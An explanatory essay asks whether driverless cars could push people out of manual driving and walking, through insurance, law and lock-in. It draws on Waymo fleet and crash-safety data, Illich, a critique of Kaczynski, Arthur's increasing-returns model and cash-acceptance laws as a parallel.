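# Could automation shut people out of driving, walking and other everyday activities?

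## The claim, and how far driverless cars have come

A driverless car does all of the driving itself, at least within set areas or conditions, so nobody inside needs to watch the road. Companies now sell rides in these cars in a number of American and Chinese cities. Some people expect the technology to push humans out of driving, and later out of other everyday activities. They usually expect walking to be next.

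Such a change could happen without a ban. Suppose a hospital technician has driven herself to work for twenty years. Her insurance premium now rises at each renewal, partly because many of the careful drivers who used to share the costs have stopped driving. The hospital turns half of its car park into a pick-up bay. When she runs into the back of a van, the owner's lawyer asks why she was steering at all, when a machine would have braked sooner. A few years later she sells the car and says it was her own choice.

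She faces practical exclusion, which means the activity stays lawful but becomes too costly, risky or awkward for most people. Under the more familiar legal exclusion, a rule forbids people to do the activity, everywhere or in some places. The argument that automation will shut people out involves both kinds and has five steps.

1. Machines become safer and cheaper than people. For driving, that means fewer crashes per mile, and a lower price per trip, than a person at the wheel can manage.
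2. Prices and insurance move people out of the driving seat. Riding becomes the cheap option, and the cost of manual driving (driving by a person, with or without assistance features) falls on a shrinking group.
3. Courts and statutes turn against those who stay. Judges and juries start to treat the decision to drive as careless in itself, and legislators close some roads to human drivers, or all of them.
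4. The same process reaches walking and other activities. Driverless traffic flows better if nobody steps off the kerb without warning, so the pressure passes from the driver to the pedestrian.
5. People end up taking less part in daily life. They go where a service will take them and do less by their own effort and judgement.

These steps might not all happen, or might happen out of order. A country might stop after the first two, with most people riding in driverless cars and a minority still insisting on driving. Lawmakers might also act before prices have led anyone to switch. The jump from step 3 to step 4 looks the largest, since the usual reason for restricting drivers is that they can kill other people with a heavy machine, which pedestrians don't have.

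The idea reached a wide public in March 2015, when Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, spoke at a developer conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk compared driverless cars to lifts, which once had human operators and now have buttons, and suggested that people might one day outlaw driving because it was too dangerous to put a person in charge of a "two-ton death machine". On Twitter the same day, Musk clarified that Tesla strongly favoured letting people drive their own cars, and that the public might outlaw this once machines were safer, but Musk hoped it would not. Musk was predicting what voters might do, not proposing a ban, though others have since seriously argued for one. Musk's argument relied on safety alone and left out the cost of insurance, which is what wears the technician down in the argument above.

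### What counts as driverless

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both at once, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person behind the wheel may look away, but must take over when the system signals. A level 4 car does all the driving within a set area or set conditions, and if something goes wrong it brings itself to a safe stop without anyone taking over. A level 5 car would do the same on any road that a person could drive. The driverless cars now on the road are level 4.

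Many of the cars that people loosely call self-driving are only level 2. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its user may go for miles without touching the wheel but is still the driver and responsible for what the car does. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has called the hope of developing such a system into a fully driverless one a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this as a jab at Tesla, which Waymo did not name. Waymo has an obvious interest in making this point, but it has some merit. A system that needs correcting only once a month can feel finished to the driver, but without a driver the car would have to handle that monthly problem itself.

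A robotaxi is a driverless car that passengers hire by the trip. They have no driving duties, and the operator looks after the car. A privately owned driverless car would also drive itself, but its owner would keep it at home. Waymo has a partnership with Toyota on such cars, according to *Waymo*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra.

These products would affect the technician quite differently. Assistance features keep her driving and, if they work, make her less likely to crash, which weakens the case against letting her drive. A driverless car of her own takes over the driving, but she still owns the vehicle and might sometimes be able to drive it herself. With robotaxis, she might own no car at all and depend on one company's service area and prices. The argument that people could lose the ability to get around by themselves is strongest against robotaxis, which are the main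 form driverless cars have taken so far.

### Where the cars are

Waymo runs the largest service in the United States. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported more than 500,000 trips a week, with roughly 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). A few days earlier Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities, with 15 more "up next". In February the company had reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. By these round numbers, the list of cities more than doubled in nine months while trips rose by about a quarter. Ridership grew much faster in 2025, when Waymo more than tripled its annual rides, to 15 million.

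Operators in California must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) examines the filings for July to September. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September. That is about 357,000 a week, or roughly seven in ten of all Waymo trips. But rides for the whole quarter were 3% lower than in the previous one. The weak weeks coincided with a pause of more than two months, lasting until the end of July, in which Waymo kept its cars off freeways. The driverless cars also still needed some human help. Waymo's remote staff assisted a stationary car 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every hundred rides.

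The fleet is just as concentrated. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates for September by city: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, a little over 50 each in Houston and Orlando, and a few dozen in Denver. Each service runs only within a mapped area. The twelve areas whose size the article gives total nearly 4,000 square kilometres, about two and a half times the size of Greater London. In October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles (some 650 square kilometres) of new coverage in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), but a commuter can give up the car only if home and work are both inside the service area.

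Waymo plans to expand well beyond its present fleet, to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require doubling its fleet in the last two months of the year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The company is funding this expansion with borrowed and invested money. Hong reported that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion. Whatever riders pay now, the "cheaper" in step 1 still depends partly on what the cars will cost to run later, which is uncertain.

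Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car, and began removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox started free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody could drive it even in an emergency. Uber, which once tried to build its own system, now offers other companies' driverless cars on its app. According to *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026), these cars were running in 7 cities in August 2026, and Uber expected as many as 15 by the end of the year. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wanted robotaxis to spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI, to avoid a public backlash.

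General Motors wound down its Cruise robotaxi business after safety incidents and trouble with regulators. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, has also closed.

China is the other large market. Baidu, the search company, reported that its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, similar to Waymo's figure at the time. Pony.ai, a smaller Chinese operator, had a little under 1,000 robotaxis that November and was aiming for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

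The business is newer in London. In June 2025, Uber and the British company Wayve announced plans for a trial there, and Waymo announced its own London service that October. Sacra describes the city as the first big foreign market where the two approaches compete directly, since Wayve relies on learned driving skill while Waymo relies on detailed maps and a larger set of sensors. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists England among ten target countries for Waymo. At the end of October 2026, Waymo's overseas expansion was still to come.

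### The share of all driving

Half a million trips a week is a small share of American driving. According to federal highway statistics from recent years, Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, about 320 billion of them in California, and have about 285 million registered vehicles.

| | Waymo | All driving | Waymo's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the United States, November 2026 | about 4,000 | about 285 million | 1 in 71,000 |
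| Miles in California, July to September 2026 | 33.3 million | about 80 billion | 1 in 2,400 |
| The same, counting only Waymo miles with a rider aboard | about 17 million | about 80 billion | 1 in 4,600 |

The last row is included because, by Hubbard's count, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles that quarter were driven without a rider. The cars were driving to a pick-up, waiting for one, or perhaps preparing for new territory. Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, reported that Waymo has now passed 300 million autonomous miles in total. Americans together drive that far in about fifty minutes, averaged over day and night.

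The share may not stay small, since a fleet that grows fivefold in fourteen months would soon change the figures in the table. But going by the Californian figures, a Waymo car covers roughly 60,000 miles a year. At that rate, the 20,000 cars planned for the end of 2027 would drive about 1.2 billion miles a year, less than 0.04% of the national total. Operators would need around 27 million such cars to drive half of American mileage, and more if many of the miles were empty ones. Americans buy only about 16 million new vehicles a year, so robotaxis will not have crowded human drivers off the roads in 2028.

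But the first signs may appear in particular cities and neighbourhoods before they show up in national totals. Insurers set premiums partly by neighbourhood, and city governments decide street by street who can use the kerb. San Francisco already has more than 1,200 robotaxis, while drivers in most of the country have yet to see a driverless car. If anyone does face the technician's troubles, it will probably be somebody in San Francisco first.

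## How an optional technology becomes hard to refuse

People stop doing things for several reasons, only some of which involve being shut out. Legal exclusion is the easiest to recognise because it requires a written rule. People can also be excluded in practice, which is harder to spot because the law stays the same and those who would have liked to carry on give up one by one.

Giving up an activity freely can look the same from outside as being pushed out of it. Suppose the hospital technician sells her car because she would rather read on the way to work. If she could have kept driving at about the old price and parking in the old place, nothing has excluded her. To tell the two apart, we need to know what would have happened if she had wanted to continue, and people seldom leave much evidence about that. The technician who gave up driving after years of rising premiums also said it was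 her own choice. In a sense she was right, because she compared her options and took the better one, but by then driving had become a much worse option than it used to be.

Losing a job to automation is different from being shut out of an activity. A taxi driver who loses his customers to robotaxis loses his income, which may be worse than anything that happens to the technician, but he can still drive to see his sister.

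### Illich's radical monopoly

The best-known account of practical exclusion comes from Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born former priest who wrote about cars, schools and hospitals in the 1970s. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he called it "radical monopoly". In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the sale of a product. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. The monopoly would be radical only if nothing but Coke could quench thirst. A radical monopoly therefore belongs to a type of product rather than a brand, and it covers a need that people used to meet by themselves. Illich objected that cars made it hard to walk, whether Americans bought Fords or Chevrolets.

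Cars let some people travel further, and shops, employers and clinics move to places that suit those people. New motorways cut through neighbourhoods and fields. People without a car then need one to reach things that were once within walking distance. Illich (1973) writes in *Energy and Equity* that vehicles "create remoteness which they alone can shrink". In his example, once ambulances exist, clinics can move further away than a parent can carry a sick child, and doctors stop visiting patients at home.

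A technology can become hard to refuse even when no law requires it. According to Illich, many people in parts of South America went barefoot or wore sandals without trouble until schools, employers and public offices began turning barefoot people away. Officials took bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress, without any conspiracy by the shoe industry.

Sometimes a law later makes the option compulsory. Illich recalled that Mexican families used to do nearly everything for a funeral themselves, except the work of the gravedigger and the priest. The first funeral homes in the cities struggled to find customers. In the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the coffin, the service and the embalming. By the time Illich was writing, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument about driving follow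 the same order, in which the market moves most people and the law then requires the rest to follow.

Illich also thought that making a product safer could strengthen its monopoly. When campaigners win safer cars and better roads, people trust and use cars more, which leaves those who walk worse off. If that is right, a driverless car that hardly ever crashes would threaten walking more than a dangerous one would.

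The account works better as a description of places like Los Angeles than as a general law. Illich put the threshold at about 15 miles per hour, and held that faster vehicles use up more of a society's time than they save. *Energy and Equity* supports this by calculating that the typical American man spends 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he works to pay for it, and travels 7,500 miles, which comes to less than five miles per hour. But Illich admitted that there was little research on how much time vehicles take up. An average like this also ignores cases where speed matters more than the total time spent, such as an ambulance taking someone with a heart attack to hospital.

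Another difficulty in applying the idea to driverless cars is that, by Illich's standards, the technician is already a captive, since she drives the kind of vehicle that crowded out walking. Driverless cars use the same roads at much the same speeds, so they do not move the hospital any further from her home. For them to crowd out manual driving, something other than distance has to change, such as parking, insurance or the rules of the road. Distance might still matter to pedestrians, because people who can sleep or work in the car may accept longer journeys, and shops and jobs may then spread out further.

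### Kaczynski's walking man

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics lecturer known as the Unabomber, murdered three people and wounded 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and got his manifesto published by threatening to kill more. Paragraph 127 of the manifesto concisely describes how an optional technology can become compulsory in practice, so it is worth answering, whatever one thinks of its author.

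Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, describes a walking man who could once go where he pleased at his own pace. The first cars took no freedom from him, because nobody had to buy one, and anyone who did could travel faster and further. As cars became numerous, governments had to regulate them with licences, tests, registration and insurance. Cities changed shape until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. They then needed a car or public transport, which Kaczynski thought gave them even less control over their movements than a car did. People who still walked had to stop at traffic lights that mainly served cars, and found country roads dangerous.

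Kaczynski concluded from this, fairly cautiously, that a new technology people are free to refuse "does not necessarily remain optional". That is hard to dispute, and Illich had said much the same 22 years earlier. But Kaczynski soon goes much further in the manifesto, claiming that technological progress can never reverse unless the whole system falls (paragraph 129) and that no law, institution or custom can give permanent protection against such progress (paragraph 133).

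In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen objects first that Kaczynski counts only the harms of technology. The manifesto leaves out vaccines, antibiotics and sewers, and the more than doubling of average life expectancy since the late eighteenth century. Moen traces this to a double standard. Kaczynski admits that pre-industrial people were powerless against disease, but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. He doesn't extend this reasoning to people whose troubles come from technology, and never argues for the difference. This one-sided accounting makes it seem that nothing would be lost by destroying industrial society.

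Moen's criticism refutes Kaczynski's verdict on technology and the case for violence he based on it. It does less to weaken his description of how cars became necessary, which Moen summarises without disputing. Moen also grants that technology is hard to control, because groups that hold back tend to lose out to groups that don't. Still, the one-sided accounting appears in paragraph 127 too. Kaczynski mentions the car owner's extra speed and range at the start, then leaves them out when he adds up what people have lost. His claim that nothing can be reversed can be tested against actual cases.

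### "Practical inescapability"

The worry also appears in official documents. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives to draw up guidelines for automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules.

Under Rule 6, introducing the technology may be ethically required if it can prevent harm. But the commission calls both a legal duty to use fully automated transport and "the causation of practical inescapability" "ethically questionable". These correspond closely to legal and practical exclusion. The commission therefore accepted that people could be wronged even if no parliament ever banned driving.

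The rule is weaker than it may sound, because "questionable" does not mean forbidden and the rule applies only where people would have to submit to "technological imperatives" and become mere elements in a network. It also leaves open how bad the alternatives must be before a technology counts as inescapable, and who would be to blame. Even if a parliament declines to pass a ban, people can be excluded in practice, usually through many separate decisions by insurers, employers, car-park owners and neighbours, none of whom set out to stop anyone driving.

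Rule 15, which covers the data that cars collect, comes closer to a usable test. Under this rule, sharing the data is voluntary only if people have "serious alternatives". By that standard, the technician's decision to give up driving was voluntary only if keeping the car was still a serious alternative. The commission was also wary of some arrangements that look voluntary, such as "pay as you drive" insurance, in which the premium depends on how much or how well the customer drives.

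### Lock-in

Economists have a more exact account of how many small choices can add up to something hard to undo. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford University, studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. Makers learn from experience, repairers learn the product, and spare parts get cheaper. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side gets ahead by chance, the next driver has a good reason to join it. In the end everyone drives on that side, an outcome called lock-in. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it might not be the better one.

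Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint a table of payoffs from Arthur's later work. People arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, and the payoff from each technology depends on how many people have already chosen it.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
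| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, and so on. After a hundred such choices, a newcomer can have 20 from A or 4 from B, which nobody has tried. If all hundred had chosen B, the newcomer could have had 34 from B. The subsidy needed to persuade someone to choose B also grows, from just over 6 for the first person to more than 16 for the newcomer. Arthur therefore warned that a small subsidy would not revive a technology that had lost, while a large one might drive out the winner.

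Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens much in real markets. If people can see that a hundred others will follow, they will choose B from the start. A company that owns B can also pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. They also found the favourite examples weak. August Dvorak himself supervised the navy study that supposedly proved his keyboard was better than QWERTY, which the world still uses. In home video, VHS overtook Betamax despite starting two years later, because its tapes could record for longer.

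These are good objections to the claim that markets often get stuck with the worse product, but they are less useful for judging who gets shut out. Nobody owns walking, so no company stands to gain by paying people to keep it up. Carmakers do have a reason to defend manual driving, as long as they earn more from selling cars that people drive. Foresight can also speed up the change. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) argued that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. For example, a teenager who expects driving to die out may never learn to drive. Liebowitz and Margolis were also less confident about law and politics, where it is harder to profit from offering a better arrangement.

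Arthur's table also doesn't show that the losing option can get worse, which matters a great deal for exclusion. B is worth 4 in the table however many people choose A. But when drivers switch to robotaxis, some of the car parks, garages and driving schools that served them may close.

Some invented numbers show the difference this makes. Suppose the technician lives in a town with 100 other drivers. Driving is worth 25 to her and riding in a robotaxi is worth 10. Every ten people who switch make riding worth 1 more to her, because a larger fleet means shorter waits. If nothing else changes, riding will never be worth more than 20 to her, so she will keep driving even if everyone else switches. Now suppose that every ten people who switch also make driving worth 2 less to her. Once 50 have switched, riding and driving are both worth 15, and if one more switches, she is better off riding.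 When all 100 have switched, riding is worth 20 to her, which is less than the 25 she originally got from driving.

In the second version she has suffered practical exclusion, although everyone in town made a sensible choice and nobody forced her. The town as a whole may still be better off, because the other hundred might each have gained more than she lost. The example does not settle whether they owe her anything.

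### Horses, lifts and cash

Horses were ordinary city transport in 1900. Most of their users gave them up freely, because a car or lorry went further and did not need feeding when idle. As horses disappeared, so did the stables, water troughs and farriers, and anyone still riding had to share the road with fast traffic. By 1960, riding a horse to an office was therefore impractical. The law played a small part in this. Motorways are closed to horses and pedestrians, but riders may still use most ordinary roads in Britain and the United States.

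The change was never generally reversed, but some people avoided it. Amish communities in Pennsylvania and Ohio still travel by horse and buggy. Enough people there do so to keep farriers in business, and shops provide hitching rails. If a technology's usefulness depends on how many people nearby use it, a minority that lives close together can keep an old one going long after the rest of the country has dropped it. Human drivers scattered across a large city would find this harder.

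Lifts, the comparison Musk chose, are a different sort of case. The German Ethics Commission also used them as a precedent, noting that automatic lifts eliminated jobs and made people afraid of breakdowns before becoming one of the safest forms of mass transport. Attendants lost paid work, but passengers still went to whichever floor they wanted and now pressed the button themselves. Few passengers seem to have missed the attendants, and although a few buildings still employ one, passengers had not been excluded from anything. The comparison suits taxi drivers quite well, but it doesn't suit the technician, who drives for her own purposes and would have to hand over the controls.

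Lifts did exclude people in another, practical way, long before they were automatic. They made it possible to put homes and offices forty floors up, where few people would take the stairs. This is Illich's argument applied to height, and the effect has little to do with whether a person or a machine operates the lift.

Cash comes closest to the situation that worries the technician. Most places haven't banned it, but some shops stopped taking it because fewer customers used it while the cost of counting, guarding and banking it remained. In practice, this excludes people who depend on cash, and it affects some groups more than others. Nordqvist (2026), in *Federal Reserve payment diary shows why many US shops still need a cash option*, reports that American consumers used cash for 14% of their payments in 2025, about six payments a month each, and that older and rural people used it more.

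Some lawmakers have responded by requiring shops to accept cash. New Jersey and Philadelphia imposed this requirement on most shops in 2019. A statewide New York law that took effect on 21 March 2026 requires food stores and other retailers to take cash, with some exceptions, according to *New York stores must accept cash. Here’s what holiday shoppers should know* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law that summer, which starts in 2028. It requires retailers that employ someone to handle purchases in person to accept cash for anything under $500, but lets them refuse notes larger than $20, according to Szalinski (2026) in *Pritzker signs new laws requiring businesses to accept cash*.

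Sweden is the most telling example because it had gone furthest in phasing out cash. Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026) describes the country as a leader in this a little under a decade ago. Land's *Butiker måste ta emot kontanter* reported shortly before 1 July 2026 that pharmacies and grocery stores would have to be able to take cash from that date. The day before the law took effect, Dagens PS reported that one grocery store was refusing cash regardless.

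The European Union has not yet settled its rules on the legal status of cash. On 10 November 2026, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board urged lawmakers to finish talks on them by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026). Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schluss mit «Cash only»* (2026) describes a plan in Germany to make cash-only businesses accept cards, since people without cash often cannot buy a kebab or a coffee. Lawmakers can evidently protect both cash and card payments.

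Laws have partly reversed the exclusion of cash users in some places, which counts against Kaczynski's claim that technology "can never take a step back". Sweden's parliament made notes usable again in the shops where people most need them, and Swedes kept their cards and payment apps. Kaczynski also claimed that all such protections eventually break down. The five-month-old Swedish law cannot refute this, and neither could any other law, since any law still in force might fail later.

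The same is unlikely for driving, however. A shop can keep a cash drawer fairly cheaply, but keeping manual driving practical might mean preserving car parks, affordable insurance and roads laid out for human reactions. Cash users also have a stronger claim to protection, because paying with coins doesn't endanger other people. Driving does, which weakens drivers' claim if a machine would endanger others less.

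## Whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers

Insurers, courts and lawmakers have little reason to turn against the technician unless driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, because the other American operators don't publish how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel.

### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows below are approximate because they are calculated from the company's percentages.

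| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

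The human figures come from police crash records and official traffic estimates. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives most weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car touched something, whoever was at fault.

Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer in those comparisons. It also can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

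The results differ a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. That would make sense if Waymo's cars rarely make dangerous mistakes but can't do much about the driver behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

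The reductions have barely changed as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes up to December 2025, after about 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% and 82% for the period up to March.

### Insurance claims and an outside check

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of claims that people make against the other party's insurance. Insurers normally pay these claims only when their own customer is at least partly to blame, so they are a better indication than crash counts of who caused the harm. Across 25 million driverless miles, according to Waymo, its cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Waymo's cars are fairly new, which might have explained some of the gap, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the researchers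 compared them only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, carried out a more independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that driverless-car companies must send to the federal government. Many of these describe tiny scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would have done so in only 22% of cases, including 64 crashes involving Waymos with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

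That gave Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions, but the researchers chose their own human benchmark and decided which crashes to count.

The reduction varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though this is based on only two crashes. It also found no improvement for cyclists, based on three crashes, about as many as human drivers would have had. Waymo's larger and more recent set of injury crashes is better evidence on cyclist safety.

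Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This must explain some of the fall in injuries, but it can't easily explain most of it, because crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, there would be about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles.

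Waymo's cars are known to have been in two fatal crashes over that distance, each killing one person. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him, according to Boing Boing (2025). Waymo said its car had been giving way to a pedestrian. A third death, not covered by these miles, happened in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man crossing the road and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. According to these reports, none of the three Waymos started the crash.

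The difference between two deaths and the 2.8 expected at the national rate is almost no evidence of whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Even zero deaths would have been weak evidence, since a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have a 6% chance of going that far without one. The usual 95% interval for rare events runs from 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of the national rate to more than two and a half times as high.

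The national rate is a rough comparison. It covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and motorcyclists die at 36 times the rate of people in cars, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). It also counts deaths, while a company's record counts the crashes its vehicles were in. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but both drivers were in a fatal crash.

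The IIHS study allows a closer comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the cities where Waymo was operating, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes, rather than the two it has had. This looks more encouraging, but the uncertainty interval still runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more.

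Waymo says it has not published a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. Instead it points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but the results suggest why deaths might fall along with injuries.

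The question may be settled soon. Over a billion miles, human drivers at the local rate would be in about 22 fatal crashes, while Waymo's cars at their present rate would be in about seven. A difference that large would be unlikely to be due to chance. The fleet Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would drive a billion miles in about ten months.

### What crash rates leave out

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a driverless car that reduces total crashes still isn't safe enough if it drives in ways that would count as negligent in a person, or if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

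Waymo's driverless cars in Atlanta and Austin sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past. American drivers must generally stop for these buses because children may be crossing. Waymo said it had finished correcting the software on 17 November 2025, and filed a formal recall in December. But Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents the regulator has identified happened after the correction. On 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the recall had worked. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March.

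The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so none of this changes the crash figures. But it matters for how we judge them, because a flaw in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once, while one person driving past a school bus doesn't make other drivers do the same. A correction can also reach all the cars, which is an advantage over human drivers if the correction works.

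Waymo's other characteristic failure is stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent one of its cars onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that the car wasn't qualified to use, and the car stopped in a traffic lane. A driver steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI also describes a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, that ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while the car was moving, then stayed on the foot for over eight minutes. The company's comparison leaves out the freeway crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that weren't touched, but human drivers probably don't stop dead in a freeway lane as often.

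Some cases are harder to judge. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph. The child had minor injuries. According to EVMagz, Waymo said its modelling showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That favours the machine's reactions, but it was drop-off time, and a careful parent might have been driving more slowly to begin with.

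Defenders of the technology reply that critics hold it to a standard nobody applies to human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, objects that we expect these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a single bad crash as decisive, but a weaker one to Koopman, who doesn't ask for perfection.

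David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, objects that cities already have proven ways of preventing deaths, such as slower streets and better public transport, and that driverless cars could add traffic. Waymo answers that a city can have both these measures and driverless cars, and that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80% before crashes rose. The 80% figure is too simple, because the effect on crashes depends on what the new miles replace. If a Waymo replaces a human-driven car, it would have to drive more than five miles for every mile it replaced before injury crashes went up, but if its passenger would otherwise have taken the train, every mile adds some risk.

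Miles driven without a rider also reduce the safety advantage. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no rider, so each mile with a rider took almost two miles of driving. If the same were true everywhere, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 65% for each mile with a rider. That would still be much safer than the technician driving herself, assuming she is an average driver.

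### Other operators

Nobody can say whether the other robotaxis are as safe, because a crash count means little without the number of miles driven. For example, Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since Uber launched a human-monitored robotaxi service in Dallas in December 2025. Whether that is a good record depends on how far the cars had driven.

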